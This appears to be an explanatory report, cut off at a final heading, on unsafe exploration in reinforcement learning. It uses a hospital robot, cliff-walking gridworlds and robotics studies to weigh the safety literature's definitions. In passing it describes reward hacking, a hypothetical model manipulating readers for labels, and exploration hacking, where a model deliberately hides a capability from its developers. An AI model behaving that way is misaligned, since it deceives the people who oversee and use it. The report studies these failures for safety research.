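# Unsafe exploration: can a learning AI cause harm with a correct reward and a correctly learned goal?

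## Learning by trial, and the two usual explanations of misalignment

Unsafe exploration is harm that a learning system causes through its actions while gathering the experience it learns from. It is studied mainly in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score, called a reward, for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. Such a program will sometimes do things whose consequences it cannot yet predict, and some of those consequences may be bad. AI safety researchers commonly trace misalignment, or behaviour that conflicts with what a system's designers intend, to either a reward that fails to capture the designers' wishes or a wrong goal that the system learned from a correct reward. Harm from exploration does not obviously have either source. The disagreement over how to classify it depends partly on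 facts about learning and partly on what people mean by misalignment.

### Agents, rewards and policies

Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards. In reinforcement learning, for which Sutton and Barto (2018) wrote the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, the program that steers the robot is called the agent, and the building with everything in it is the environment. At each moment the environment is in some state, which includes where the robot stands, which doors are open, and how much charge the battery has left. The agent takes an action, such as a turn or a step forward, and the state changes. The rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state is its policy. Policies are often probabilistic, in which case π(a|s) is the probability that the agent takes action a in state s.

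The reward is the number that the agent receives after each action. The hospital's engineers might give 20 points for a delivery, take away one point for every minute on the way, and take away 1,000 for a fall down the stairs. The agent's task is to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, usually discounted so that later rewards count slightly less. An episode is one self-contained run, here a single delivery, after which the robot starts again from the pharmacy. Training is the period in which an algorithm changes the policy based on the rewards, and deployment is the period in which the system does its actual job. The two overlap in online learning, where the robot keeps learning while it serves real wards, so any damage it causes in order to learn happens in the hospital.

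### Why a learner must try what looks worse

Suppose the robot has found a corridor that takes 10 minutes. An untried passage behind the laundry has, on the information so far, a 30 percent chance of taking 6 minutes and a 70 percent chance of taking 14. The expected time through the passage is 11.6 minutes, so the corridor is better for a single delivery. For a hundred deliveries, it is better to try the passage first. That trip takes 1.6 minutes longer on average, but it has a 30 percent chance of revealing a saving of 4 minutes on each of the remaining 99 trips, an expected gain of nearly 119 minutes. An agent that always took the action that looked best would never enter the passage, so it would never collect that gain or correct its estimate.

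Exploration means taking actions partly to learn from them, rather than only for the reward the agent currently expects. All autonomous learning agents sometimes need to explore, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper that did much to set the agenda for practical safety research. But the sum above holds only if the worst outcome is a slow trip. If the passage ended in a staircase and the robot wrecked itself on the first try, it could not make up the loss over the remaining 99 trips.

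Many algorithms explore without making any such calculation. The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy exploration: with probability 1 − ε the agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, and with probability ε it picks an available action at random. Suppose the robot passes the top of a staircase on every trip and has four possible moves there, one of which leads over the edge. With ε at 0.1, the chance of a random move over the edge is 0.1/4, or 2.5 percent, on each pass. The chance of at least one fall in a hundred passes is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, about 92 percent. Learning about stairs doesn't change this figure, because the 1,000-point penalty lowers the move's estimated value and the random draw doesn't depend on estimated values. Practitioners usually shrink ε as training proceeds, which reduces the later risk but not the early risk. Amodei and colleagues object that neither this rule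 nor R-max, a method in which the agent treats unexplored actions as promising until it has tried them, steers the agent away from danger.

Policy-gradient methods work differently. They adjust the probabilities in the policy directly, so the variety in the agent's behaviour comes from the policy itself, and that variety tends to shrink as training goes on. The agent may then settle too early on a poor solution, a problem that *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces back to work from 1991. The common remedy is an entropy bonus, which is extra reward for varied behaviour. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

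H(π) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), summed over the actions a.

With four moves and natural logarithms, an even spread gives an entropy of about 1.39. A policy that puts 97 percent on one move and 1 percent on each of the others gives about 0.17, and a policy that always makes the same move gives zero. In the formulation of *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018), the agent then learns from an augmented reward:

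augmented reward = r + τH(π),

where r is the ordinary reward and the weight τ sets how much variety is worth. A large weight keeps the policy exploratory, and a small one lets it become nearly deterministic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a recent tutorial, notes that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training algorithm, often includes entropy as a helper term, while in the method known as SAC it is part of the main objective.

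Near the staircase, an entropy bonus works differently from a random draw because the agent weighs variety against reward. For a single decision, the policy that maximizes expected reward plus τ times entropy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated value. If τ is 1, then once Q includes the 1,000-point penalty, the probability of stepping over the edge is practically zero. Before the first fall, however, Q is only a guess, and the agent earns the bonus for giving the fatal move some probability along with the harmless ones. The agent is therefore protected only after it has experienced the penalty, which may be too late.

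### A boat and a coin

Misspecification means that the reward or feedback used in training does not match what the designers want. A standard example is a boat in the racing game CoastRunners, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The game awards points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. Their agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players. More practice would not have fixed this, because the reward for hitting targets had changed which policy was optimal (DeepMind, 2020),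 so a perfect learner would have circled too.

Goal misgeneralization is the case in which the training feedback was right, but the agent learned a different goal and pursues it competently in new situations. The standard example uses CoinRun, a platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each level starts with a character at the far left and a single coin at the far right, and only the coin earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had earned exactly the same reward in training, so the training levels did not favor the intended goal. Placing the coin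 at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The size of the failure is hard to judge, because an agent that simply runs right will hit some coins by accident. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59 percent of levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent.

The word "competently" in that definition separates goal misgeneralization from capability misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference with a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its visual input upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. This is capability misgeneralization: the agent acts incompetently in new situations, whatever its goal. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot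 that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward. The agent observed these penalties, and the researchers would have liked it to stop following and explore until it found the right order. An agent can evidently go wrong by exploring too little as well as by exploring carelessly.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with a wrong goal can bring about arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent agent only causes accidents. That ranking seems fair for an agent in a game, but it is less reassuring for a robot working among patients, where an accident may cause serious harm.

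### How strongly researchers state the two-way split

The two-way split is the claim that misalignment has two sources, misspecification and goal misgeneralization. Its firmest statement is in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, April 2025), a Google DeepMind plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match or exceed skilled adults over a wide range of tasks. The paper names "two possible sources of misalignment", specification gaming (its term for what happened to the boat) and goal misgeneralization. It argues briefly that misalignment arises because the specification is either incorrect or underspecified. If it is underspecified, several goals fit it on the training data but lead to different behavior on new data.

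This division of the ways a specification can fail looks close to complete, but it does not cover all harm. Shah and colleagues call a system misaligned only when it causes harm for reasons that lie in the system or its training and that the designers would not endorse. They put harm that the system did not know it would cause in a separate category, "mistakes". Earlier in the same chapter, they divide the internal reasons for misaligned behaviour less neatly, into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition "from other causes", and warn that the two may not be clearly separable.

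Other works leave open whether there are more than two routes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the same two and repeats the coin example, but introduces them by saying that misalignment "can arise in multiple ways". *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) similarly says that reward maximization can produce misaligned agents in multiple ways, "including" these two, which it then calls the two general ways of concern. Shah and colleagues (2022) present goal misgeneralization as "another pathway" beside an incorrect specification, without claiming that there are only two. Of these four works, only the DeepMind plan claims that there are only two routes. The weaker claim, that these are the two routes most worth worrying about, has much broader support, and a counterexample from exploration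 would barely affect it.

### An older list, with a place for exploration

Nine years before the DeepMind plan, Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as a separate problem, alongside avoiding negative side effects, avoiding reward hacking, scalable oversight, and robustness to distributional change. They sort the five problems by where in the process things go wrong. With side effects and reward hacking, the designer has written down the wrong objective. With scalable oversight, the designer has the right objective, or at least a way to evaluate it, but cannot do so often enough. With safe exploration and distributional change, the objective is correct, and the system would behave correctly if it had perfect beliefs. It causes harm because it acts on insufficient or badly chosen data, or because its model is not expressive enough.

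They illustrate all five with a robot that cleans offices. If the engineers reward it for an office free of visible mess, it might cover the mess with something it cannot see through, which is reward hacking. If it learned its methods in an office, they may be dangerous on a factory floor, which is distributional change. Safe exploration concerns the robot's experiments. It should try different ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and it could still do so even if the engineers have set an appropriately heavy penalty for short circuits. Amodei and colleagues add that it often takes very little prior knowledge to tell which experiments are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

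The boat fits under reward hacking on the 2016 list. The coin has no entry of its own, and the closest is distributional change, since Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as one type of failure on unfamiliar inputs. Safe exploration is also on the list, but it doesn't obviously correspond to either source in the two-way split. The 2016 list covers accidents, which Amodei and colleagues define broadly as unintended and harmful behaviour, while the DeepMind sentence is about misalignment in a narrower sense, so the two don't yet contradict each other.

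Discussions of unsafe exploration tend to conflate three questions. The first is whether an agent can cause harm by exploring when its reward is correct and it has learned no wrong goal. This is a question about how learning works, and cases and theorems can answer it. The second is whether such harm would refute the two-way split. Someone can accept that the harm happens but argue that it is not misalignment, or that the reward or the learned goal was at fault after all. The third is whether the failure is one of capability or of alignment, which depends on where one draws the line between lacking knowledge and having the wrong aims. Answering yes to the first question does not settle the other two.

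## What counts as unsafe exploration

Researchers have defined safe exploration as avoiding accidental mistakes, improving one particular kind of exploration, or keeping the total loss from learning low. These definitions cover different events. They also make different assumptions about fault, so the choice of definition can determine in advance whether exploration counts as a separate source of misalignment.

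We can compare them using three accidents at the hospital. In each, the engineers have correctly set the penalty for injuring someone at 1,000 points, the same as for a fall down the stairs.

The robot swerves as it passes a patient in a corridor. Its estimates already rank a left turn as the worst of its four moves, but the epsilon-greedy rule picks a move at random, and the robot turns left into the patient.

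Opening the door is a deliberate experiment. The robot trains in a different hospital for each delivery, and it has learned to try unfamiliar doors early in a run because some lead to shortcuts. This door might save three minutes. It opens onto a busy treatment room, and the robot has no information about the one in five chance of hitting somebody. It pushes the door and injures a nurse.

Trying the laundry passage first is a well-judged risk. Over a hundred deliveries, it gains about 117 points on average. During the trial, the robot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting somebody, which lowers the expected value by 0.1 points. The robot's program estimates all of these odds correctly and sends the robot in. The passage turns out to be slow, and the robot hits a porter on the way.

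Amodei and colleagues suspected that following a coherent plan of exploration over a long period could do more harm than acting at random, because a robot returns to its usual behaviour after one random move but may push every door on the floor if it is experimenting on purpose.

### Whose accident?

In machine learning, safe exploration usually means that the agent makes no mistakes, even by accident. Rohin Shah, later the first author of the DeepMind plan, described this usage in an online exchange with Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher. Published work supports his description. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, ask how to avoid, or at least minimize, the damage that exploring does to the learning system or to any other system. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulated environments and measuring tools,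 compares algorithms by how well they avoid "costly mistakes while learning". OpenAI's *Benchmarking safe exploration in deep reinforcement learning* (2019) sets a stricter standard, that robots that interact with people should never injure them while exploring. Shah noted that epsilon-greedy exploration fails the strict standard because a random move can lead into a trap, a state from which the agent can never again reach good outcomes.

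Hubinger objected in 2020 that the word "accidental" is unclear until someone specifies whose perspective it refers to, and he worked through three answers.

For an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident. The swerve, the door and the laundry passage all count, even though the engineer chose the random rule and could have calculated how often it would cause a collision. The boat in the lagoon also counts, because its designers did not intend its behavior. Hubinger objected that accidents in this sense include most of what AI safety researchers worry about.

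From the model's own perspective, an accident is a failure that it did not intend or would not endorse afterwards. This definition applies only to a model coherent enough to have intentions. If the robot is such a model, the door is a clear accident, because the robot hurt a nurse when it meant only to find a shortcut. The swerve fits the definition less well, because the robot did not choose the move at all. The laundry passage could be classified either way, because the robot would regret the injury but would make the same decision again given the same information. Hubinger also argued that preventing accidents of this kind is part of making models more capable.

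The remaining candidate is the loss function, the formula that training uses to score the model's behaviour. A failure would then be accidental if it earned a very low reward. Each of the three collisions carries a 1,000-point penalty, so all three count, whether the decision was reckless or unlucky. A fully trained robot that falls down an unfamiliar staircase a year later also loses 1,000 points. Hubinger concluded that on this reading every failure to generalize would be an accident, and safe exploration would just be the problem of generalization.

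Shah replied that he had never proposed the usage as the best definition. He did not want safety researchers to give an established term a second meaning. He agreed that the engineer's perspective makes little sense for powerful AI systems, but he defended it for current ones. Someone training a self-driving car wants it to learn without a single collision, and she can use her knowledge of roads to guide the training. As far as he could tell, the existing algorithms all improved exploration by the engineer's standards and not by the agent's.

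That is a reasonable defence, and it suggests limiting the engineer's reading to the failures that exploring causes. The reading would then no longer be too broad, but the word "accidental" would add very little, and the definition would depend on what counts as exploring.

### Exploration across episodes and within them

Shah distinguished two activities that are both called exploration. Across-episode exploration is variation that the training algorithm adds between training runs to collect data about where the reward is. Within-episode exploration is information-seeking by the learned policy during one run, usually to work out which of many possible environments it is in. Shah's example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. Its designers varied the details of the game during training, and the system learned to check how much health a monster called Roshan had in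 the current match.

Ordinary episodic training produces the second kind without any added mechanism, because the algorithm makes behaviour more likely when it leads to more reward in the same episode. If the robot tries a door, finds a shortcut and delivers the medicine three minutes sooner, that delivery scores higher and the algorithm reinforces trying doors. But trying the laundry passage adds an average of 1.6 minutes to the current episode, and the benefit comes in later ones. An algorithm that scores each episode separately counts only the delay, so it trains the robot to stay out of the passage. If designers want information about the passage, they have to add something to the training that makes the robot try it.

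Designers routinely build in exploration. Besides random moves and entropy bonuses, they use random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where it cannot yet predict the output of a fixed, randomly generated neural network. This method achieved a record result on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that requires an unusual amount of exploration. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2024), in *Behind the Myth of Exploration in Policy Gradients*, describe adding such exploration terms as common practice, although they argue that the terms can also be understood as aids to numerical optimization. Designers also use entropy bonuses to train language models to reason. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Guide Their Own Exploration?*, criticize these bonuses for encouraging superficial variety and propose a replacement, also added by designers, that is based on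 the model's own training updates.

An agent may never learn within-episode exploration, even where it would be useful, if experimenting early in an episode would lose it reward. *Free Play*, an essay by the writer Gwern, proposes starting every episode with a fixed period in which all rewards are zero, so that the agent can investigate its surroundings "before the dangerous part of the episode begins". This is sensible in a simulator, but in a working hospital it would suspend the 1,000-point penalty while the robot was trying doors, which is when the penalty is needed.

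Hubinger built his definition on Shah's distinction. Designers have to add across-episode exploration, so it can conflict with maximizing reward in the current episode. He proposed that safe exploration research is best understood as improving across-episode exploration, which at present mainly means reducing how much actual reward is lost to it. The problem is most serious in online learning, where a system might crash a real car to collect more data about crashes. He deliberately worded the definition broadly because he also wanted to ask whether exploration could collect data that improves a model's goal as well as its skill.

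The swerve clearly fits this definition because the training algorithm added the random move, which lost the robot 1,000 points. The laundry passage also involves across-episode exploration, but there is little to improve because the program had already accounted for the risk correctly. The door falls outside the definition because the learned policy pushed it to help with the delivery in progress.

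Shah asked Hubinger for a situation that would count under one definition but not the other. Hubinger declined because he doubted that "accidental mistake" had a clear meaning. The door example is such a situation, because engineers would call it a mistake made while exploring, but better across-episode exploration would not necessarily prevent it. This is a serious gap in Hubinger's definition, because a learned experiment can hurt someone just as badly as a random one.

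### If episodes disappear

Alex Ray, who had worked on Safety Gym, doubted that the distinction would last. He expected episode boundaries to weaken and probably become obsolete, partly because people learn and are generally intelligent without having episodes. Across-episode and within-episode exploration would then merge, and he was content to call the result safe exploration. For a robot that learns continuously on the wards, there is no obvious reason to count each delivery as a separate episode.

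Ray also questioned whether there is a sharp line between accidents and everything else. A robot arm that hits a table has had an accident, but designers also want to avoid movements that wear out its joints slightly faster than necessary. He expected outcomes to range smoothly from wanted to unwanted, and thought an important aim was to learn about the unwanted ones from as few examples as possible. He mentioned a joke that, with current methods, an agent learns not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. On this view, an algorithm that learns faster is for now also safer, because it needs fewer collisions.

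Hubinger largely agreed, and said he had perhaps overstated the distinction. He still worried that an agent left to explore for its own purposes would seek information that serves its current goal, and none that would help anyone correct that goal. A further reply to Ray kept the distinction but no longer defined it by episodes. According to this reply, in every known deep reinforcement learning algorithm, gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters) rewards some exploration and not the rest. At present, the rewarded exploration is within episodes and the unrewarded exploration is across them. Without episodes, one could still ask whether the optimizer rewards a given piece of exploration.

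This version is better, but the entropy bonus complicates it because gradient descent does reinforce the variety that the bonus rewards. Hubinger acknowledged the related problem that when across-episode exploration is learned this way, the other terms in the objective limit it, and safe exploration becomes hard to separate from specifying the objective well. The distinction is easier to maintain if we consider only the task's own reward. Training on delivery times and collisions alone would teach the robot to try some doors but not to make random turns.

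In the report *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that researchers choose to call an episode from the period over which training actually pushes a model to optimize, and the two can differ. In one example, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the designers call each day an episode. Agents trained with simple policy-gradient methods learn to take the point, which fits the standard account. But agents trained with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, sometimes learn to give the points away. In results from Krueger and colleagues that Carlsmith reprints, three of five Q-learning agents learned to take the point, and two gave the points away almost 90 percent of the time.

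Across-episode exploration requires giving up reward now for the sake of later episodes, so a training process could encourage it without anyone having planned to. Carlsmith describes another way this could happen. If developers let 1,000 agents play 100 games each and keep the one that does best in the last game, this somewhat favours agents that sacrifice the earlier games, for example by using them for experiments. He calls his understanding of the algorithms hazy and recommends examining the details of each training process and running experiments. The claim that designers must add across-episode exploration is therefore a good rule for ordinary episodic methods, with exceptions that depend on the algorithm.

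### Counting the total loss

A commenter on Hubinger's post suggested dispensing with the distinction. One could treat the whole series of episodes as a single decision problem and measure regret, the reward lost over the whole of learning compared with the best policy for the true environment. For K episodes,

Regret(K) = Σ (V* − V_k), summed over the episodes k = 1 to K,

where V* is the expected reward per episode of the best policy and V_k is the expected reward of the policy that the agent uses in episode k. If a catastrophe would dominate the total, an algorithm with low regret has to be safe while it gathers information. The aim of safe exploration research would then be the same as the aim of research on learning in general.

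By this measure, the swerve is a poor way to learn. If the chance of a harmful random move is 2.5 percent, as it was at the staircase, the robot loses 25 points on average with each pass, while a delivery through the corridor earns only 10. Trying the door loses about 200 points in expectation and could save only 3. It doesn't matter that the robot could not have known, because its behavior is compared with a policy that suits the true environment.

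The result is very different for the laundry passage. The passage is slow in this hospital, so the robot loses 4 points in time and 0.1 in risk by trying it once. A robot that refused to try it in a hospital where the passage was fast would lose 4 points on each of its hundred trips, or 400 in total. The porter's injury barely changes the result, because V_k is an average over everything that might have happened. Adding up the rewards the robot actually received would count the injury as a loss of 1,000 points, but the same decision would then look good or terrible depending on luck.

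Regret thus handles well-judged risks better than the other definitions do, and it covers both kinds of exploration. But it includes harm only to the extent that the reward does, and it lets an algorithm make up for an injury with enough fast deliveries. Some researchers therefore add a separate condition. *DOPE* (2021) requires every policy that the agent uses while learning to keep a measure of harm below a known limit. If that limit were one point of expected harm per delivery, the robot could try the laundry passage, but it couldn't turn at random beside patients or push the treatment-room door. Which policies stay below the limit depends on the environment, which the agent doesn't know yet, so it has to start with a policy already known to be safe.

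### Exploits, side effects and withheld exploration

Exploring often leads an agent to discover behaviour that its designers dislike, but if the agent then repeats the behaviour because it is rewarded, the repetition is a reward exploit, like the boat's circles in the lagoon. Suppose a news service trains a model to earn as many "unbiased" labels from its readers as possible. While exploring, the model happens to vary its articles in a way that manipulates readers into giving the label more freely. It keeps manipulating them because this earns more labels, and it would continue if the developers switched off all exploration.

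A side effect can also persist without any exploit. The robot's fastest route may pass a ward where its wheels wake the patients every night, and the reward may not account for noise. Once the robot has settled on that route, the harm comes from routine deliveries. It would have come from exploration if the robot had woken the patients while testing whether the route was shorter.

To distinguish unsafe exploration from other failures, it helps to ask whether an agent with the same reward and full knowledge of its surroundings would have done the same thing. Such an agent would still circle the lagoon, manipulate the readers and drive past the ward, but it would not make the random turn, push the treatment-room door or enter a passage that it knew to be slow. This check is not sufficient, because an agent that fails through incompetence in a new building would also have done better with more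 knowledge, even if it was not exploring. Exploration hacking is a different problem, in which a model deliberately withholds exploration to influence its own training, for example by choosing wrong answers so that its developers never discover a capability.

The rest of this report uses "unsafe exploration" in its broad sense, to mean harm that an agent does while gathering the experience it learns from. The swerve, the door and the laundry passage all count, whether the training algorithm or the learned policy caused the trial. In online learning, even routine actions supply data, but that alone does not make harm from a settled habit unsafe exploration. A harmful experiment can be unsafe exploration even if the risk was worth taking, and whether or not the reward was correct.

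## How harm occurs when the reward and the goal are both correct

A learning agent can cause harm even if its reward is right and it has learned the right goal. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The reward scores every outcome as the designers would, harm included.
2. The agent pursues that reward and not some substitute for it.
3. While it learns, the agent sometimes takes actions that it did not choose for results it could count on.
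4. Some of those actions do harm.

If all four premises hold for an agent, it can cause harm that neither a flawed reward nor a wrong goal explains. One clear case is enough to establish the conclusion, which is only that such agents are possible.

The first premise is easy to accept in a small artificial world, where the designers can list everything that might happen and assign a value to each outcome. It is harder to accept for a hospital, and some critics reject it altogether because they think a correct objective would also count harm done during learning.

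The question assumes that the agent has already learned the correct goal, which excludes many apparent examples. A robot on its first day of training has not learned any goal yet, so its first fall down the stairs is weak evidence about agents with correct goals. A convincing example would involve an agent that has learned what its designers wanted and still does harm by exploring.

The third premise follows from the need to explore, but the fourth depends on the environment. It hardly applies to Atari games, and *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that researchers don't care if their agents die millions of times there. Designers can sometimes make the premise false in the real world too. Amodei and colleagues mention a robot helicopter whose program makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. They doubt designers could do the same for an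 agent that runs a power grid, because nobody could list all the possible failures in advance.

An agent with a correct reward and a correctly learned goal can still cause harm in four ways. The training algorithm may make it take a random action. The agent may not know what an action will do. It may be able to predict the result but unable to learn the penalty without incurring it. Or it may know the odds and take a risk that is worth taking.

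### Random moves beside a cliff

Sutton and Barto's textbook has an example in which the agent has learned the right values and still comes to harm. The agent moves around a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. It starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right corner, and the ten cells between them are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each ordinary step and 100 points for a step into the cliff, which also puts it back at the start. The best path goes up one cell, right 11 cells along the edge of the cliff, and down one cell to the goal, for a total loss of 13 points. The grid has no randomness, so an agent that follows this path exactly never falls.

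The textbook compares two learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both use the epsilon-greedy rule with ε at 0.1. Each keeps a table with an estimated value Q(s, a) for every action a in every cell s. After each move, it shifts the estimate part of the way towards a target:

Q-learning target = r + max Q(s′, a′), the maximum over all actions a′ in the next cell s′

Sarsa target = r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next.

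Q-learning values a cell as if the agent will act perfectly from there on, so it can learn the correct values of the best path even though the agent sometimes moves at random. Sarsa bases its estimates on the actions the agent actually takes, including the random ones.

Once it has learned these values, the Q-learning agent walks along the edge. There are 11 cells from which a single wrong move takes it over: the starting cell and the ten cells directly above the cliff. In each of them, the chance of a random move over the edge is 2.5 percent, as it was at the staircase. Ignoring the detours that other random moves cause,

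P(at least one fall) = 1 − 0.975¹¹ ≈ 0.24.

The agent falls on about one attempt in four. Each fall sends it back to the start, so it may fall again before it arrives. On average, it falls 0.32 times for every arrival and loses 32 points from falling, compared with 13 from the walk itself.

For a Sarsa agent, each cell above the cliff is worth about 2.5 points less because a random step could take the agent over the edge. Crossing ten such cells lowers the expected reward by about 25 points. A path along the top row takes 17 steps, only four more than the shortest path, and exposes the agent to the cliff only in the starting cell. Sarsa learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid and earns more reward during training than Q-learning.

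The Q-learning agent falls because Q-learning evaluates one policy while the agent follows another, which includes random moves. The reward is correct, since it penalizes falls heavily and the policy that maximizes it never falls. The learned values are also correct for the best path. If someone set ε to zero, the same agent with the same values would walk to the goal without falling. Better estimates can even lead to more falls, because an agent with rough estimates may still wander some distance from the edge and move closer as its estimates improve. Sarsa avoids most of the falls with the same reward. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both algorithms end up on the best path, so Sarsa stays farther from the edge only while the agent still makes random moves.

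*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reports the same difference in agents that use neural networks instead of tables. In one of its test environments, a gold coin is worth 50 points and ends the episode. On the way, the agent can drink a flask of whisky for 5 extra points, but this raises its exploration rate to 0.9, so it then moves mostly at random. Rainbow, an algorithm based on Q-learning, drinks the whisky because it values the cells beyond the flask as if it could still walk straight to the gold. With a Sarsa update instead, Rainbow learned to walk around the flask.

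### Noise that wears out robots

Robots have continuous controls, so designers usually make them explore by adding random noise to each motor command. This can damage the robot even when there is no hazard nearby. *Evaluation of physical damage associated with action selection strategies in reinforcement learning* (Koryakovskiy, Vallery and colleagues, 2017) describes Leo, a two-legged robot that can learn to walk by first observing a preprogrammed controller and then improving on it. Without that controller, Leo's gearboxes withstand only five minutes of learning, because the learning strategy demands large and rapidly changing torques. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that random noise causes jerky motion and other drawbacks on three real robots. For one of them, which moves by tendons, the paper concludes that deep reinforcement learning is impractical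 with noise drawn independently for each command.

These cases are less clear-cut than the cliff example. Koryakovskiy's team measured gearbox fatigue separately from the reward, so one could argue that the reward should have included it. But a penalty for wear would mainly have changed the motion the robot learned, and the algorithm would still have added noise to that motion.

Changing the noise makes the robot move more smoothly. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, studied "red" noise, in which each disturbance resembles the one before it, so that the robot drifts instead of shaking. When they moved a simulated robot arm by noise alone, the jerk was 0.12 on their measure with red noise, compared with 2.35 with ordinary independent noise. When they trained agents on four simulated tasks, red noise cut the jerk to about a third with no significant loss in final performance.

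However, red noise also carried the arm's gripper further from its starting point, to an average maximum of 61 centimetres instead of 25, and it can drive a robot into the limits of its workspace. Koryakovskiy and colleagues found a similar trade-off for Leo. One method of exploring drastically reduced gearbox fatigue but led to many falls, and the method that earned the most reward led to the most falls. One of their own methods did better than epsilon-greedy exploration on fatigue, falls and reward. Engineers can evidently reduce the damage by choosing the noise well, without changing the reward, but they may replace one kind of damage with another.

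### Not knowing what an action will do

The robot that pushed open the treatment-room door chose to do so without knowing that somebody might be standing behind it. Similarly, the cleaning robot does not know that its wet mop can cause a short circuit. A correct reward specifies how bad a short circuit is, but the agent still has to learn which actions cause one.

Any agent can do harm out of ignorance, but exploration makes ignorance a reason to act. Under methods that reward novelty or treat untried actions as promising, the less an agent has learned about an action, the more attractive the action becomes. Suppose each unfamiliar door in a hospital has a 1 in 50 chance of opening onto a staircase that a robot would fall down. A robot that tries 100 unfamiliar doors has an 87 percent chance of at least one fall, since 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, while another with the same reward and goal could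 stay safe by keeping to the doors it knows.

### Learning a penalty by incurring it

An agent may also be able to predict exactly what an action will do without knowing how the reward function will score the result. Suppose the hospital's engineers have set a penalty of 500 points for blocking a fire exit. The robot has a perfect map and can predict that parking in a certain spot will block the exit. But the penalty is written in the engineers' code, and the robot receives it only after parking. The reward function is correct, but the agent has to learn it gradually from the rewards it receives for individual actions.

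An agent that could read the reward function and predict the results of its actions would avoid this problem. Many current methods are model-free, meaning the agent learns the value of actions without a model that predicts their results. Saunders and colleagues point out that, without prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one.

Suppose every entry in the table for the cliff grid starts at zero. All rewards in the grid are negative, so an action's entry drops below zero once the agent tries it. A step over the edge therefore looks better than the actions already tried until the agent takes it, and the agent would take it even with ε at zero. One fall is enough to correct the entry. If the algorithm moves its estimate halfway to the target, for example, a fall lowers it to −50 or less. But the table stores each cell's entries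 separately, so the agent learns nothing about the next cell from a fall and may have to fall from all 11 cells.

An agent can keep causing accidents even when the penalty for them is very large. Saunders and colleagues tested this in three Atari games by treating certain outcomes as catastrophes, such as moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. In one version of the experiment, the agent could still cause catastrophes but received a penalty each time. For Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than all the reward available in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, which caused more than ten thousand in each game, but the rate did not appear to fall to zero in any of the three games. The third game, Space Invaders, is a poorer test of a correct reward because the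 algorithm capped rewards at plus or minus 1 and so couldn't represent a very large penalty.

The researchers traced the result in Pong to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) explains how this happens in deep Q-networks (DQNs), which replace Q-learning's table with a neural network. A DQN trains on a store of recent experience. As the agent gets better at avoiding an accident, accidents become rarer in the store. Once they have dropped out, nothing in the training data discourages the agent from repeating them. Keeping all past experience only delays the problem, because the dangerous states become a vanishingly small share of the data. A table doesn't have this weakness, because its entries for the edge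 of the cliff don't change while the agent is elsewhere.

To prevent forgetting, Lipton and colleagues train a second network on a separate store of states that came shortly before a catastrophe, and use its predictions of danger to lower the value of approaching such states. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) instead proposes forbidding any action that has already proved catastrophic, assuming the agent can recognize a catastrophic mistake when it happens. Both methods should reduce repeated accidents, but the agent has to discover the danger first, which may be acceptable when the accident dents a robot but not when it injures a patient.

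### A robot on an island

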